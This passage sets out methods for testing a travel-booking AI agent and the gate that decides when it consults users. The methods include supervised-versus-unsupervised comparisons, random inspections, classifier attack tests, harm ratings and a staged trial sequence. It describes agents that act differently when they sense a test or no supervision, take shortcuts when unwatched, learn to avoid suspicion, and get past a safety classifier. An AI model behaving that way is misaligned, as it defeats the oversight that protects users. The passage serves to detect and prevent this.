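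Two standard learning algorithms did well on the visible rewards in this and similar tasks but badly on the hidden scores, unsurprisingly, since the agents had no information about those scores. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

A developer could give the travel agent the same bookings under two conditions, both in a test environment that records everything. In the first, the agent's instructions mention a gate and a user who is watching, while in the second the agent is told that the user is away and no gate is running. If 10 of 500 actions are wrong in the first condition and 30 of 500 in the second, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 6.4 points, and the agent is probably responding to supervision. If there is no difference, the agent may be equally careful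 in both conditions, or it may have recognised both as tests.

Random inspections can reduce the incentive to cheat, as Leike and colleagues suggest. If an agent gains 3 points from a shortcut and loses 30 when caught, the shortcut stops being worthwhile once inspectors check more than a tenth of the runs. This works only if the agent can't tell which runs inspectors will check, and if the inspectors can recognise the shortcut.

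Developers also need tests they don't use for training. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode and shared some of them with Anthropic. Anthropic used these to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure includes the attacks Anthropic had worked with, so it may understate the miss rate on new ones.

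Finally, a developer should check that actual harm falls along with predicted takeovers, using a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the user noticing it. In its study of flagged sessions, Anthropic had a model rate the severity of harm from 0, for a reversible change in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. The model separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. To check for gaming, the developer should also apply these scales to a random sample of sessions, because an agent that has learned to avoid suspicion is less likely to be flagged.

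### A test sequence for the travel agent

Medicine offers a model for combining these methods. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends six stages for software that helps choose heart drugs. They run from tests on past records, through a silent trial and a randomised trial, to monitoring in everyday use. The travel agent's developer could use a shorter version:

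1. Test the predictor on recorded sessions that are more recent than its training data and include new users. Before looking at the results, fix the threshold, the pass marks and the rules for excluding data.
2. Run the gate silently until users have taken over 300 times. At a base rate of 2% and seven actions per session, this takes about 2,100 sessions. Check payments separately, since they may account for only a few of the 300 takeovers.
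3. Plant 300 errors in trial accounts, such as wrong dates, hidden fees and non-refundable fares. Make half of the runs look unsupervised, and have an outside team keep some of the errors secret from the developers.
4. Let the gate act in a random half of real sessions, and have users supervise the agent as before in the other half. The agent asks before every payment in both groups. When the gate would normally ask about a low-stakes action, it stays silent one time in ten. Compare the number of wrong bookings, the time that users spend and the takeover rates.
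5. Extend the gate to more users in stages, while reviewers who don't know its decisions judge a random sample of actions every week. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which an agent moves from silent running to full review and then to spot checks, and a person approves each move on the basis of recorded evidence.

The developer should repeat the silent running and the planted-error test for each new version of the agent or the predictor, each new type of task, such as booking hotels, and each new group of users. If the developer only rewords the gate's questions, repeating the randomised trial may be enough. The developer should also retest if users start approving nearly everything or notice fewer planted errors than before, or if forecasts no longer match the observed takeovers.

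A new version may need retesting even if it is probably better than the old one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much testing a cautious assessor would need to show that a self-driving car causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In their example, 69 million miles without a death are enough for the first version, partly because the assessor already has good reason to trust it. The second version needs no further testing if she is certain that it is at least as safe, about 19 million more miles without a death if she is 99% sure, and about 170 million if she is 80% sure.

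A single serious failure should also trigger a retest, whatever the averages show. If the gate lets through a non-refundable booking that the user would have stopped, the agent should ask before every booking until the developer has found the cause and added similar cases to the planted errors.
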